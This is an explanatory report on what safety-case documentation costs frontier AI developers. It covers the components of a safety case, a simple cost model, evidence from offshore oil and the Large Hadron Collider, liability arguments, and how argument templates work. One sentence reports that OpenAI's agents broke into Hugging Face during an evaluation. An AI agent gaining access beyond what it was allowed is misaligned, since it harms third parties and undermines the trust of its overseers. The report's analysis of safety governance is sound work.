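# What safety case documentation costs AI developers, and how templates and standards reduce it

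## What a safety case is and what has to be written down

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil installations and railways have long written them, because regulators in those industries must approve the case before licensing the operator to build or run the facility. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, took up the idea around 2024. The developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model publicly. Someone who did not write the case then checks it, and the result goes to the decision-maker.

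*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) separates the cost of managing risk to a reasonably high standard from the cost of keeping records and arranging them into an explicit argument. A developer that already tests and safeguards its models carefully should need little extra safety work, but it still has to write the case. The cost of writing it depends on which documents are needed, who writes them and how often they have to start over.

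### Scope, objectives, arguments and evidence

Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into four components and illustrate them with an invented language model. They use the example only to show the form, and do not claim that a real case built this way would be sound.

| Component | What the developer writes down | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the system is, who can use it and how, and the conditions under which the argument holds | A model with one trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account; an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff |
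| Objectives | What "safe enough" means | A probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Arguments | The claims that together imply the objective, and how confident the developer is in each | The model is not capable enough to cause such harm, because it stays below a set of capability "red lines" |
| Evidence | The results and records behind the claims, and how the developer produced them | A risk identification report, expert advice on where the red lines belong, capability tests, a report from outside testers who attacked the model, and a forecast of later capability gains |

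Scope is especially hard for AI developers to define. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too narrow, the argument leaves out risks that are the designer's responsibility, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for risks that nobody in the company controls. Because a great many people use a frontier model for open-ended purposes, its developer cannot work through every risk scenario one at a time. The developer could write a case for a single application instead of a general release, which is easier to argue but gives up part of the market.

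A claim is a statement that the developer has to show is true. Evidence is the test result or record that supports the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Suppose the claim is that the invented model cannot help anyone carry out a major cyberattack, and the evidence is a low score on a set of hacking tests. The score supports the claim only if the tests resemble real attacks, the testers brought out the model's full ability, and the red line is set correctly. Someone has to write down and defend each of those steps. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a published AI example that skips them and rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on the evidence. Reviewers are supposed to treat a system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so a gap like this counts against the developer.

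The example uses an inability argument, which is an argument that a system is safe enough because it cannot cause the harm in question. Buhl and colleagues expect early AI safety cases to take this form, since developers can use results from the dangerous capability tests they already run. Once a model passes the red lines, the argument no longer works, and the developer has to show that safeguards keep the model from doing harm, that the model reliably behaves well of its own accord, or that other AI systems have verified that it will not cause harm. There are no well-established methods yet for producing that evidence, so a developer would have to work out the method as well as write up the result.

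### Checklists, system cards and safety frameworks

AI developers already produce a good deal of safety paperwork, and some of it looks like a safety case. A checklist, for example, records the practices followed, such as which tests the team ran and which standards the design meets. Every item on it can be true while the remaining risk is still too high. A safety case differs because its top claim has to be about the outcome, namely that the system does not pose unacceptable risk.

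A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, giving its test results and describing its safeguards. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already make inability arguments implicitly. The reader has to work out why these tests and scores should be reassuring. Turning a system card into a safety case would mean writing out that reasoning in full, along with the assumptions it depends on.

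A safety framework is a company-wide policy for all of a developer's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the timing of evaluations and the conditions for halting development or deployment among the usual contents of a framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. It requires a model that reaches the "High" capability level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. Deciding whether a given model's safeguards do so takes judgement, and a safety case is one way to set out the grounds for that judgement. Buhl and colleagues say the case must show that the developer followed its own framework and also explain why following it makes the risk acceptable,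 and therefore why the thresholds are set where they are.

### The documents, stage by stage

Work on a safety case starts with records. For the invented model, these are the evaluation reports (with methods, results and test scripts), the notes of the expert consultation, the outside testers' report and the model's technical specification, which together make up the *evidence file*. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to start the file during design and training, working from a rough sketch of the intended argument, so that they notice missing evidence while they can still collect it. The file can become very large for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026, deals with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored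 attempts at tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends storing transcripts of what agents did in a form that nobody can edit.

Next, the writers define the scope and the objective, then split the objective into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test or a record to support. The result is an *argument outline*, which safety engineers often draw as a diagram in a notation such as Goal Structuring Notation.

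The writer turns the outline into the *safety case report* by linking the evidence to the claims. For each of the lowest-level claims, the writer cites items from the evidence file, explains why they are relevant and sufficient, and states what the reasoning assumes. This step makes the report long. In 2024 Anthropic published outlines of possible arguments, which it called sketches, and warned that a full safety case "could easily be hundreds of pages long" because it would also need quantitative assessments, mitigation protocols and experimental designs.

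The reviewers then write a *review report*. They check whether the smaller claims imply the objective and whether the evidence supports them, and they may repeat some of the tests. Each objection they raise is a defeater, a stated reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a version of this in OpenAI's guidelines. A team member other than the author looks for flaws in the case and independently assesses the risk in a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. Review therefore creates work for the reviewers and also for the writers, who must answer the objections and may have to revise the case.

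A *decision record* sets down who approved the system and on what conditions, or who refused and why. In OpenAI's scheme, the safety case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the leaders in charge of a run are held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident response. This gives them a reason to care about the quality of the safety case.

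The developer must keep the case up to date after approval, because the argument holds only while its assumptions do. The invented case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for a stated amount of further training. Beyond those margins the developer must prepare a new case. A fixed date or a new jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards) might also trigger a revision. This stage produces a *revised case* and the monitoring results that prompted it. An up-to-date case can also save work. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues imagine an incident team that sees a jailbreak on social media and consults the existing case to judge whether the safeguards still suffice. Under OpenAI's more drastic guidelines, a new finding that could invalidate the case, such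 as a security hole, should set off a plan to pause all the affected training runs.

One model may go through several of these stages more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, use by the company's own staff and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The post does not describe each review as a complete new safety case, but the access and the safeguards differ each time, so at least part of the argument has to change.

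### From nuclear power to AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Until then, and for long afterwards in other sectors, operators mostly showed that an installation was safe by showing that it followed set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in that approach, because operators could satisfy the rules without examining the safety of the whole system. A safety case makes the operator responsible for explaining why the system is safe. The practice spread to petrochemicals, rail and defence, and later to aerospace and self-driving cars. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys.

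Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, partly because rare accidents make such evidence hard to gather. Practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics argue that a good case is very hard to write or review, and that a poor one gives false assurance.

Safety cases came to AI in 2024, when Buhl and colleagues and a separate group led by Clymer proposed them for frontier models, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) made them a research programme. Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older tradition of safety engineering, think these versions leave out much of that tradition. In it, developers build the case alongside the system, from the start of development until retirement, whereas the AI versions mostly justify a finished model at release. Feakins and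 colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because the test planes stayed in the air. Starting a safety case just before release may also take a team more hours, if nobody kept records of earlier decisions.

### Who writes AI safety cases now

The AI Security Institute publishes sketches, which are best guesses at how to argue that a particular system is safe, and templates, which developers can fill in for their own systems. In the same article that describes the incident team, Buhl and colleagues at the institute say that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so full and correct safety cases are not yet possible.

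Feakins and colleagues report that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. OpenAI went into more procedural detail in its September guidelines, which followed a summer in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. By November OpenAI counted safety cases among the new processes it had introduced, and wrote that its requirements were slowing the release of models. However, having a process does not mean that the resulting cases meet the nuclear standard, and the September guidelines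 cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. The guidelines do partly address the objection from safety engineers, because they require developers to start making the safety argument during training.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement under strong pressure to let development continue, and an industry standard for the document would be hard to write. The problem is more serious for the strongest models, where a safety case matters most, than for weaker ones, where an inability argument may still be enough.

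### What the law requires

No AI law in force appears to require a safety case by name, but this reading rests mainly on how developers describe their obligations and would need to be checked against the wording of the statutes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act. The framework describes processes for assessing and reducing severe risks from the models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A developer could use such material as evidence or as the basis for an argument, but a framework and risk assessments become a safety case only when somebody connects them to a claim about a particular system.

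Some pressure for firmer rules comes from the industry. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. In December its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they did not say how this would be enforced or what part governments would play. The British approach is softer still. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements, and offers help with best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. So for now, AI developers largely decide for themselves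 how much of a safety case to write and what form it takes.

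## What the documentation costs

### Two kinds of cost

Buhl and colleagues distinguish risk management costs, which come from the safety work itself, from documentation costs, which come from recording that work and using it to argue that a system is safe. A safety case adds documentation costs for every developer, but it should add risk management costs only for those whose safety work is below a reasonably high standard. Buhl and colleagues don't give a figure for either cost.

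The distinction between risk management costs and safety case costs becomes harder to apply once somebody starts writing the safety case. For example, a developer might have tested whether its model can help with hacking, but only with prompts in English. The writer of the safety case notices that the claim covers users everywhere while the evidence covers only one language, so the team spends 15 person-days running the tests in other languages. Sorting costs by type of work would put those days under risk management, because they were spent on testing. Sorting by cause would put them under the safety case, because nobody would have run the tests without it.

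Buhl and colleagues would presumably call this a risk management cost prompted by the safety case, since a developer with reasonably high standards would have run the tests anyway. But "reasonably high" has no fixed meaning, and most missing tests look obvious in hindsight, so two companies could do identical work and report quite different costs for their safety cases. Some tests really are documentation costs. If a team has lost the logs of an old evaluation and repeats it so that a reviewer can see the results, it learns little about the model, and the expense is mostly due to poor record-keeping.

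It seems best to compare costs by kind of work, and to list separately any tests the team ran only to fill a gap in the argument. A template might shorten the writing, but it won't shorten the tests, so a developer that combines the two costs can't tell how much a template saved. The separate list also helps anyone judging whether safety cases are worthwhile, since a test that uncovers a real danger is a benefit as well as a cost.

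### A simple cost model

A developer's total documentation cost over some period, D, depends on how many cases it writes and how often it has to revise them:

D = F + N(R + S + V) + U × M

The figures in the table are invented, and serve only to show how the formula works.

| Term | What it stands for | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| F | Set-up: training, tools and procedures, paid once | 120 person-days |
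| N | Number of safety cases | 1 |
| R | Keeping the records for one case | 40 person-days |
| S | Structuring those records into an argument | 90 person-days |
| V | Review of one case, including the writers' answers | 20 person-days |
| U | Number of later updates | 0 |
| M | Cost of one update | Not needed while U is 0 |

The first case takes 120 + 40 + 90 + 20 = 270 person-days, which is more than a year's work for one person. The second takes only 150, because the developer has already done the set-up. Three cases take 570 person-days, or 190 each, and ten take 1,620, or 162 each. The average stays above 150 unless each case takes less work.

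The savings worth pursuing depend on how many safety cases a developer writes. Set-up is the largest item for a developer that writes one case, at 44% of the total cost. For a developer that writes ten, set-up falls to 7% and structuring rises to 56%. Cheaper training would therefore help the first developer a good deal but the second hardly at all. Updates can involve all three per-case activities on a smaller scale, and their cost depends on how much of the old argument still holds.

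The formula treats its terms as independent, although bad records make structuring slower and a muddled argument takes longer to review. It gives a junior engineer's day the same weight as a chief scientist's. It also omits the cost of delay. If a company holds back a release for two weeks while a reviewer reads the case, the review may take only a few person-days, but the company loses two weeks of sales.

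There is little evidence on the size of F, but some on what it includes. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, asked people who work with assurance cases what made them difficult. An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it can also concern properties such as reliability or security. The main complaints were a lack of tools, poor integration with the rest of the development process and a shortage of experienced staff. A company can deal with the first two largely in advance, by buying software and changing its procedures. The staff shortage is harder to fix with a single payment, because beginners are likely to be slow on their second and third cases too, so some of the apparent set-up cost may belong in S.

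### Structuring: the Large Hadron Collider

The closest thing to a measurement of S comes from particle physics. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, describes an assurance case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The collider's beams carry enough energy to damage the machine, so a protection system diverts them into a large graphite block when it detects a problem. The assurance case is an argument that this system works.

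The finished argument has 506 nodes (boxes in the diagram), including 146 claims, 105 defeaters and 70 items of evidence. Four people built it over about three months. They first spent two weeks collecting and studying documents, then about seven weeks on the argument, with each person taking one of four subsystems. They met twice a week for around two hours to check how the branches fitted together. Early drafts used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same thing, and reviewers could not tell whether the differences were deliberate, so the team had to agree on a vocabulary and go back through the diagram. They made 2,543 changes to it in all. Five more engineers then reviewed the result for two weeks.

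Viger and colleagues report that the work took 91.9 days. This is a total of person-days, since two junior engineers booked 28 days each, a full-time senior engineer 31.4 and a part-time senior engineer 4.5. They conclude that the time was negligible compared with the roughly ten years it took to build the collider, but those ten years are calendar time, during which a great many people worked.

Comparing costs in money is fairer. The protection system cost about $200 million. If an engineer's day cost $1,000 (an assumed rate, since the study gives none), the argument would have cost about $92,000, or less than 0.05% of that. The share is so small partly because the hardware was so expensive. The team's rate of five or six nodes per person-day is probably more helpful for other uses. Two of the researchers had earlier described cases of 14 to 513 nodes for seven other industrial systems,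 so even at a constant rate, S could vary more than thirtyfold between systems.

Nearly all of the 91.9 days went on structuring. CERN's engineers had already built and described the system, so the team could cite existing papers and technical reports and had to create almost no records. The team also needed almost no set-up, because its members already knew the notation and had the software. Three of the four worked for Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian firm that specialises in assurance cases, and the fourth was a doctoral student with four years of research in the field. The firm had also audited parts of the protection system between 2009 and 2012. The study describes all four as having considerable experience, though its table of hours lists two as junior.

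Another organisation would probably need more time. Few have such a team. The table of hours leaves out the three senior CERN experts who checked the argument afterwards and the five extra reviewers, who would have added 50 person-days if they had worked full time for their two weeks, though they may well not have. The case also covers only one of the two main hazards, the loss of particles from the beam, and omits magnet quenches, in which a superconducting magnet suddenly stops superconducting. The firm makes its money from assurance cases, so it has an interest in showing that they take little time, but it published the whole case, which lets others judge the work.

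However, the 91.9 days include the time the team spent learning about the system. A developer's own staff would already know most of what the team had to learn.

An AI developer would usually start from a worse position than this team did. The collider had been running for years, and its designers could explain why each part was there. The writer of an AI safety case may be arguing about a model that changes during training while test results are still coming in. An inability argument might need fewer nodes, but each one could take longer to defend because experts disagree about questions such as where to set a capability threshold. The invented figure of 90 person-days is about right for experienced specialists with good records, but probably low for a company writing its first case.

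### Preparation and remedial work: offshore oil

Figures from the British offshore oil industry allow a rough comparison between the cost of writing a safety case and the cost of the safety work around it, which the collider study does not. In July 1988 a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, the government required a safety case for every offshore installation in British waters. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation unless the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had accepted its case. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) puts the industry's compliance costs up to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

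Most of that money did not pay for safety cases as documents. Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for the regulator, 16 of them oil and gas operators and five owners of mobile drilling rigs. They got usable cost data for 19. The breakdown for 1992 to 1995, which includes some spending that was still a projection at the time, looks like this:

| Type of spending | £ million | Share of total |
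|---|---|---|
| Preparing safety cases | 134.5 | 14% |
| Remedial work on installations | 779.6 | 80% |
| Safety management, safety departments, training and work permits | 56.7 | 6% |
| Other | 0.3 | Less than 0.1% |
| Total | 971.0 | 100% |

For every pound the companies spent on preparing safety cases, they spent nearly six on changing the installations. The largest named item, at £201.7 million, was temporary refuges, where a crew can shelter during an emergency. Moving or separating the living quarters cost another £120.5 million.

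Preparation fell from half of the spending in 1992 (£31.6 million out of £63.7 million) to 8% in 1995. Presumably companies had to assess their risks and draft their cases before they knew what to rebuild. Measuring only the first year would therefore have overstated the share of spending that went to paperwork over the four years.

The £134.5 million is an imperfect measure of documentation cost. It appears to include quantitative risk assessment, which calculates how likely various accidents are and how many people they would kill. Most companies hired contractors for that part of the preparation. It is closer to risk management than to documentation, but the researchers' table does not separate it from the writing. The figure also omits most of the managers' time, because only six of the oil companies counted it, and the researchers thought the true total might be about £100 million higher.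 Adding all of that to preparation, along with the £56.7 million of internal costs, raises preparation's share of the spending to about 27%. Even at that share, which is almost certainly too high, remedial work would account for nearly three-quarters of the spending.

Many of the companies also told the researchers that they could not easily separate what they had spent because of the regulations from what they would have spent after Piper Alpha anyway. Some had started work before the regulations existed because they expected something like them. The extra hacking tests raise the same problem of attributing costs, on a much smaller scale.

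A safety case for an existing installation cost at least about £470,000 on average, in the money of the time. That figure is the £102.1 million that the 19 companies spent preparing such cases, divided by the 216 that the whole industry submitted. The true average must have been higher, because other companies wrote some of the 216. These cases covered whole platforms and rigs, so the figure is a poor guide to the price of an AI safety case, but it does show that a 14% share can still be a large sum.

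When HSE's assessors had a concern, they sent the company a formal note. By March 1995 they had issued 588 notes on matters that would or might prevent acceptance. HSE looked at companies' responses in a limited number of cases. About 10% of those notes led to tangible safety improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to management systems. The rest led to more documentation but no direct change to the installation. For 45% of the notes the company clarified its argument, and for another 45% it supplied more information.

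Paperwork may have accounted for less than 90% of the money spent. The major changes that followed HSE's assessments cost from about £10,000 to £8 million each, so a few of them could cost more than hundreds of clarifications. HSE also points out that companies probably fixed many problems before submitting a case, because they knew that assessors would probe it, and a count of notes doesn't include those improvements.

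### Complaints about paperwork

Managers in the offshore industry mostly supported safety cases, but many complained that preparing and submitting one was too bureaucratic and that the regulations were too inflexible. Supervisors on the installations also had to follow more formal procedures and document more of what they did, which meant extra paperwork long after the case was finished. Some sceptics told the researchers that the process had produced a great deal of paperwork and no real improvement in safety.

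Smaller companies found the bureaucracy a particular problem, although large ones also complained about it. Three of the smaller companies could not take part in HSE's survey because their managers were too busy. If those were the companies that struggled most, the survey understates the difficulty.

One drilling company objected to writing a separate safety case for each of its rigs when some were identical in design. Managers at smaller operating companies said similar things. Under the cost model, the regulations made the company pay R + S + V for every rig, although most of S should have been the same each time. It can make sense to look at each rig separately, since two rigs of one design may differ in age, crew, upkeep and location, but those differences call for new evidence and a few new claims rather than a whole new argument.

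More recent interviews suggest that people in the field disagree about how heavy the burden is. For *The many faces of safety cases*, Stålhane and Myklebust (2023) interviewed 35 experts from 17 companies, mostly in Norway and Sweden. None of the companies developed AI systems. Only five of the 17 said that writing a good safety case takes a lot of time. Stålhane and Myklebust nevertheless report that people often see the work as bureaucracy that takes effort away from "real engineering work".

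The choice of interviewees may explain part of this. They were mainly safety case authors, assessors and other risk specialists. Stålhane and Myklebust mention as a possible weakness that they spoke to no software developers or mechanical engineers, who have to interrupt their work to supply the evidence. Some of the other 12 companies also may not have brought up the subject. Timing may matter too. Thirteen of the 17 wanted to start the safety case as early as possible, but only three developed it continuously alongside the product, so the rest would have had more to reconstruct later.

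For comparison, Caseley (2003), in *Safety Process Measurement*, a report for the British Ministry of Defence, estimates that safety accounts for 1% to 15% of the cost of buying and supporting military equipment, though he calls the range speculative. He calculated a figure of about 1.3% for one project, but commercial restrictions kept him from giving the details. Both figures cover all safety work, including hazard analysis, so documentation alone would cost less.

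### Effort at AI developers

All of these figures come from outside AI. It is unclear whether any AI developer has published the staff time it spent on a safety case or risk report. Anthropic has warned that a full case could run to hundreds of pages, and OpenAI has said that its new requirements were slowing model releases. Both statements suggest that the burden is considerable, but neither can be converted into person-days. An engineer can export a page of test results in minutes, while a page that defends a capability threshold may take weeks. Release delays may also come mostly from the tests, the safeguards or the review rather than the writing.

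At an AI company, much of R should take little staff time per item, because computers can store evaluation results and transcripts automatically. Most of the time would probably go to recording decisions, such as why the team chose one test over another. V could be much larger than the invented 20 person-days, since Buhl and colleagues suggest a separate internal review team, and OpenAI's guidelines call for a dissent report and approval by several senior leaders.

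A developer could settle much of this by publishing its timesheets for a single safety case. To be useful, the figures would have to separate record-keeping, structuring and review, include senior managers' time, and list the tests the team ran only to support the argument. They should also give the size of the argument, so that other companies could compare their own rate of work.

### Whether documentation saves money

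*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that better documentation of risk management can make frontier AI development both safer and cheaper. It recommends that developers write a safety case for each major model release, covering any unexpected capabilities they discovered during training.

Kierans and colleagues start from American negligence law. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and courts do not have to accept common industry practice as reasonable. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though many tugs went without one. The court compared the low price of a radio with the value of the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues think a court could use voluntary standards in the same way, in particular the AI Risk Management Framework published by NIST, the American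 standards agency. Developers who follow that framework document how they make decisions about risk, so they can show a court that they took care and should therefore face less liability.

Kierans and colleagues add two further sources of savings. In the nuclear industry, insurers, credit rating agencies and courts look at how well an operator governs itself, and earlier research with judges, attorneys and insurers found that thorough documentation can improve an operator's access to insurance and finance. Clear rules also make investment less risky. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American nuclear operators, and they credit it with helping the industry grow. They would like a similar cap for AI developers that obtain a safety certificate.

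A rough calculation shows why the argument is attractive. A safety case that takes 270 person-days (an invented figure) costs $270,000 at an assumed $1,000 a day. If the developer might one day face a $100 million claim, the safety case pays for itself if it lowers the chance of having to pay that claim by 0.27 percentage points. If potential damages were in the billions, an even smaller reduction would be enough.

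However, Kierans and colleagues do not estimate that effect, and it could go the other way because records can also help a plaintiff. A developer that released a model despite staff doubts about a safeguard would be better off in court without a record of those doubts. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a court might consider internal practices revealed through a subpoena, and that a company strengthens the claim against it if it admits to serious risks and then fails to act on them. They promise savings only to responsible developers. A company does not know in advance what its own documents will reveal, and companies with the most to hide have good reason to document less.

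A developer could not get the savings from a liability cap by writing a safety case today, because they depend on a law setting the cap, and both the certificate and the cap are still proposals. A cap also lowers the developer's costs partly by leaving someone else to bear the losses above it. Kierans and colleagues make the same point about nuclear power, where the cap does not reduce the harm an accident could do. A cap may therefore benefit developers without lowering the total cost to society.

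The offshore companies in the Aberdeen survey reported less than £20 million of financial benefits from 1988 to 1995, against £134.5 million for preparing safety cases alone. All the companies also said in interviews that they had seen benefits they could not quantify, such as less downtime and fewer accidents. HSE had expected the benefits to build up slowly. It forecast between £2.6 billion and £4.6 billion over the 15 years to 2006, mostly from fewer ordinary accidents, compared with costs of roughly £1.6 billion to £2.4 billion.

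Those forecasts cover the whole programme, though, including the new refuges and fire protection, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the safety case documents themselves. The managers' views give the documents some support. They generally thought that changes in attitudes and management had improved safety more than the physical work had, and that formal risk assessment helped them spend money where it mattered.

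The collider study gives another reason for caution. It identified ten risks that the public documents did not describe in detail, and CERN's experts agreed that all ten were relevant, but the engineers may already have known about them. Viger and colleagues do not estimate the value of the findings. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, note that many people have questioned whether the practice justifies its substantial cost.

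How expensive documentation seems also depends on what it is compared with. A safety case might cost less than a lawsuit but more than a checklist. Kierans and colleagues compare documentation with the present secrecy around AI development. Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with fixed rules, and expect that showing compliance with a rule will often be cheaper for developers. They make an exception for badly written rules, which can force companies to pay for useless precautions.

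Kierans and colleagues accept that documentation may raise costs and slow development at first, as they think it may have done in aviation, but they believe these effects are smaller than people usually claim. In effect, they argue that a developer spends money now and saves later, but they support the later savings with analogies to other industries, without cost figures. Until an insurer offers a lower premium to developers with a good safety case, a developer would be wise to budget for the full cost of the documentation and not count on any savings.

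## How a safety case template works

A safety case template is a ready-made argument with blanks that a developer fills in for a particular system. It already breaks down a broad claim, such as that a model is safe to release, into testable statements. The developer still has to supply facts about its own model and decide whether the argument suits it. In the cost model, a template should mainly reduce S, the work of structuring records into an argument. A team can also use it early on to see which records to keep, though it doesn't remove the work of keeping them.

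### The parts of a template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. One step in the argument contains most of the parts that any template has. In that step, the developer wants to show that the model is bad at finding security flaws in software. Nobody can test that in general, so the template replaces it with the narrower claim that the model fails a particular set of test tasks. The template fixes the basic wording of both claims and leaves blanks for the name of the task set, the score that counts as failing and the score the model got. A *side-claim* states the condition that makes the replacement fair, which is that the tasks and testing conditions resemble real attacks. The developer has to support the side-claim with separate evidence.

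Goemans and colleagues call this kind of step *substitution*. They also use *decomposition*, which splits a claim into parts, for example by dividing all cyber risk into kinds of attack. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), whose templates for autonomous vehicles influenced this one, use three more rules, drawn from a study of real safety cases. *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise, for instance by turning "rarely fails" into a failure rate. *Calculation* works out a value from other values, and *evidence incorporation* attaches a test result or record directly to a claim. With only five rules, a reviewer knows what to look for at each step, such as a reason to think that the parts of a decomposition cover the whole, or that the two things in a substitution are sufficiently alike.

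Those reasons belong in the side-claims, which are easy to leave out. Bloomfield and colleagues omit many side-claims from their diagrams to save space, and warn that a real safety case would have to state and justify them. A developer that copied the diagrams unchanged would have an incomplete argument.

Each branch of the argument ends in evidence, and a good template indicates what kind. Bloomfield and colleagues split this last step into two claims, that a report appears to show the result and that the report is trustworthy. If an outside firm tested the model, for example, the developer would cite the firm's findings and also show that its testers were competent and tested the right version. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the need for further evidence could continue forever, since evidence about the evidence must be trustworthy too. When the same evidence of trustworthiness applies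 to many reports, they suggest making that argument once, in a separate branch.

Many templates also include defeaters, which are objections to the claims in a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If the claim is that a model cannot write working attack code, a tester who got it to do so has a rebutting defeater, while one who notices that the developer tried only simple prompts has an undercutting defeater. A ready-made list saves the writer from thinking up the common objections, though it can't include those specific to the system.

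Finally, a template has conditions of use, which may be scattered through the introduction and footnotes. The cyber template is meant for deployment decisions. It assumes that the model would be harmless even without safeguards, and that someone has already decided how much risk is acceptable given the model's benefits. If one of these conditions doesn't hold, the argument fails even if the developer has completed the whole template.

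### Templates, patterns and sketches

Templates differ in how much thinking they leave to the user. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two extremes. One is like a legal form for a will, where the lawyer has done all the thinking and the user only adds names and details. The other is like a word processor template, which handles standard formatting and leaves the content to the writer. They regard their own templates as scaffolding that helps users develop and communicate their own understanding of a system.

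A pattern is smaller than a template. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a reusable fragment of argument that deals with one recurring problem and that writers can combine with other fragments. The pair of claims about a report and its trustworthiness is a pattern, since a writer could use it dozens of times in one safety case.

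A sketch, by contrast, covers a single system, often an imaginary one, and has no marked blanks. A developer that wants to reuse a sketch must first work out which sentences apply to any model and which apply only to the original. Lee and colleagues treat that conversion as a separate task and present their work as a way to turn sketches into templates and patterns.

Authors don't use "template," "sketch" and "pattern" consistently. Goemans and colleagues describe their template as "sketching" a safety case, and Lee and colleagues' patterns run from a top claim to the evidence, so they are closer to small templates. A developer choosing between such documents would do better to check how much of the text it could keep unchanged than to rely on the title.

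### Scaffolding for autonomous vehicles

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their templates at Adelard, a London consultancy, for the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. They had two machines in mind: a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over fairly easy ground, and a surveillance drone. Both rely on machine learning, for example to recognise objects in camera images.

The top claim is that "System S is acceptably safe", where S is a blank. The template splits it into three claims:

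- The safety requirements capture everything the system must do to be safe.
- The system meets those requirements when it enters service.
- It will go on meeting them as the system and its surroundings change.

The phrase "acceptably safe" is also a sort of blank to fill in. Bloomfield and colleagues define it using British defence policy, which requires named officials to accept the remaining risk, and they note that other industries would use other criteria.

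Separate templates then cover the requirements, the analysis of hazards, a sensor that uses machine learning, a safety monitor and later changes to the system. In the requirements template, for example, the developer must show that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid to establish that they are good enough. The requirement "Stop within ten metres of detecting a person" is well defined, but it would be invalid if ten metres were too far to prevent an injury. A set of requirements that mentioned only people would be incomplete if the vehicle also shared the road with cattle.

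For each property, the report explains what machine learning makes difficult. Engineers normally trace a requirement to the component that fulfils it, but with a neural network they may only be able to trace it to the whole network or to a broad set of training data. They also can't guarantee that a learned component will always meet a requirement, so Bloomfield and colleagues recommend defining an acceptable level of performance as clearly as possible. Choosing that level takes someone who understands both risk management and the statistics of machine learning.

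Most of the report's 135 pages consist of discussion like this, and the fixed text is a small part. That makes the templates harder to misuse, but a newcomer has to read and understand them first, which adds to the set-up cost. Bloomfield and colleagues tested their ideas at two workshops in 2020 and report that they were well received. They planned to fill in the templates for an actual vehicle next, so the report can't show whether a complete case would be coherent. They also leave important subjects for later, including the role of human operators and the hardware and software that run the learned components.

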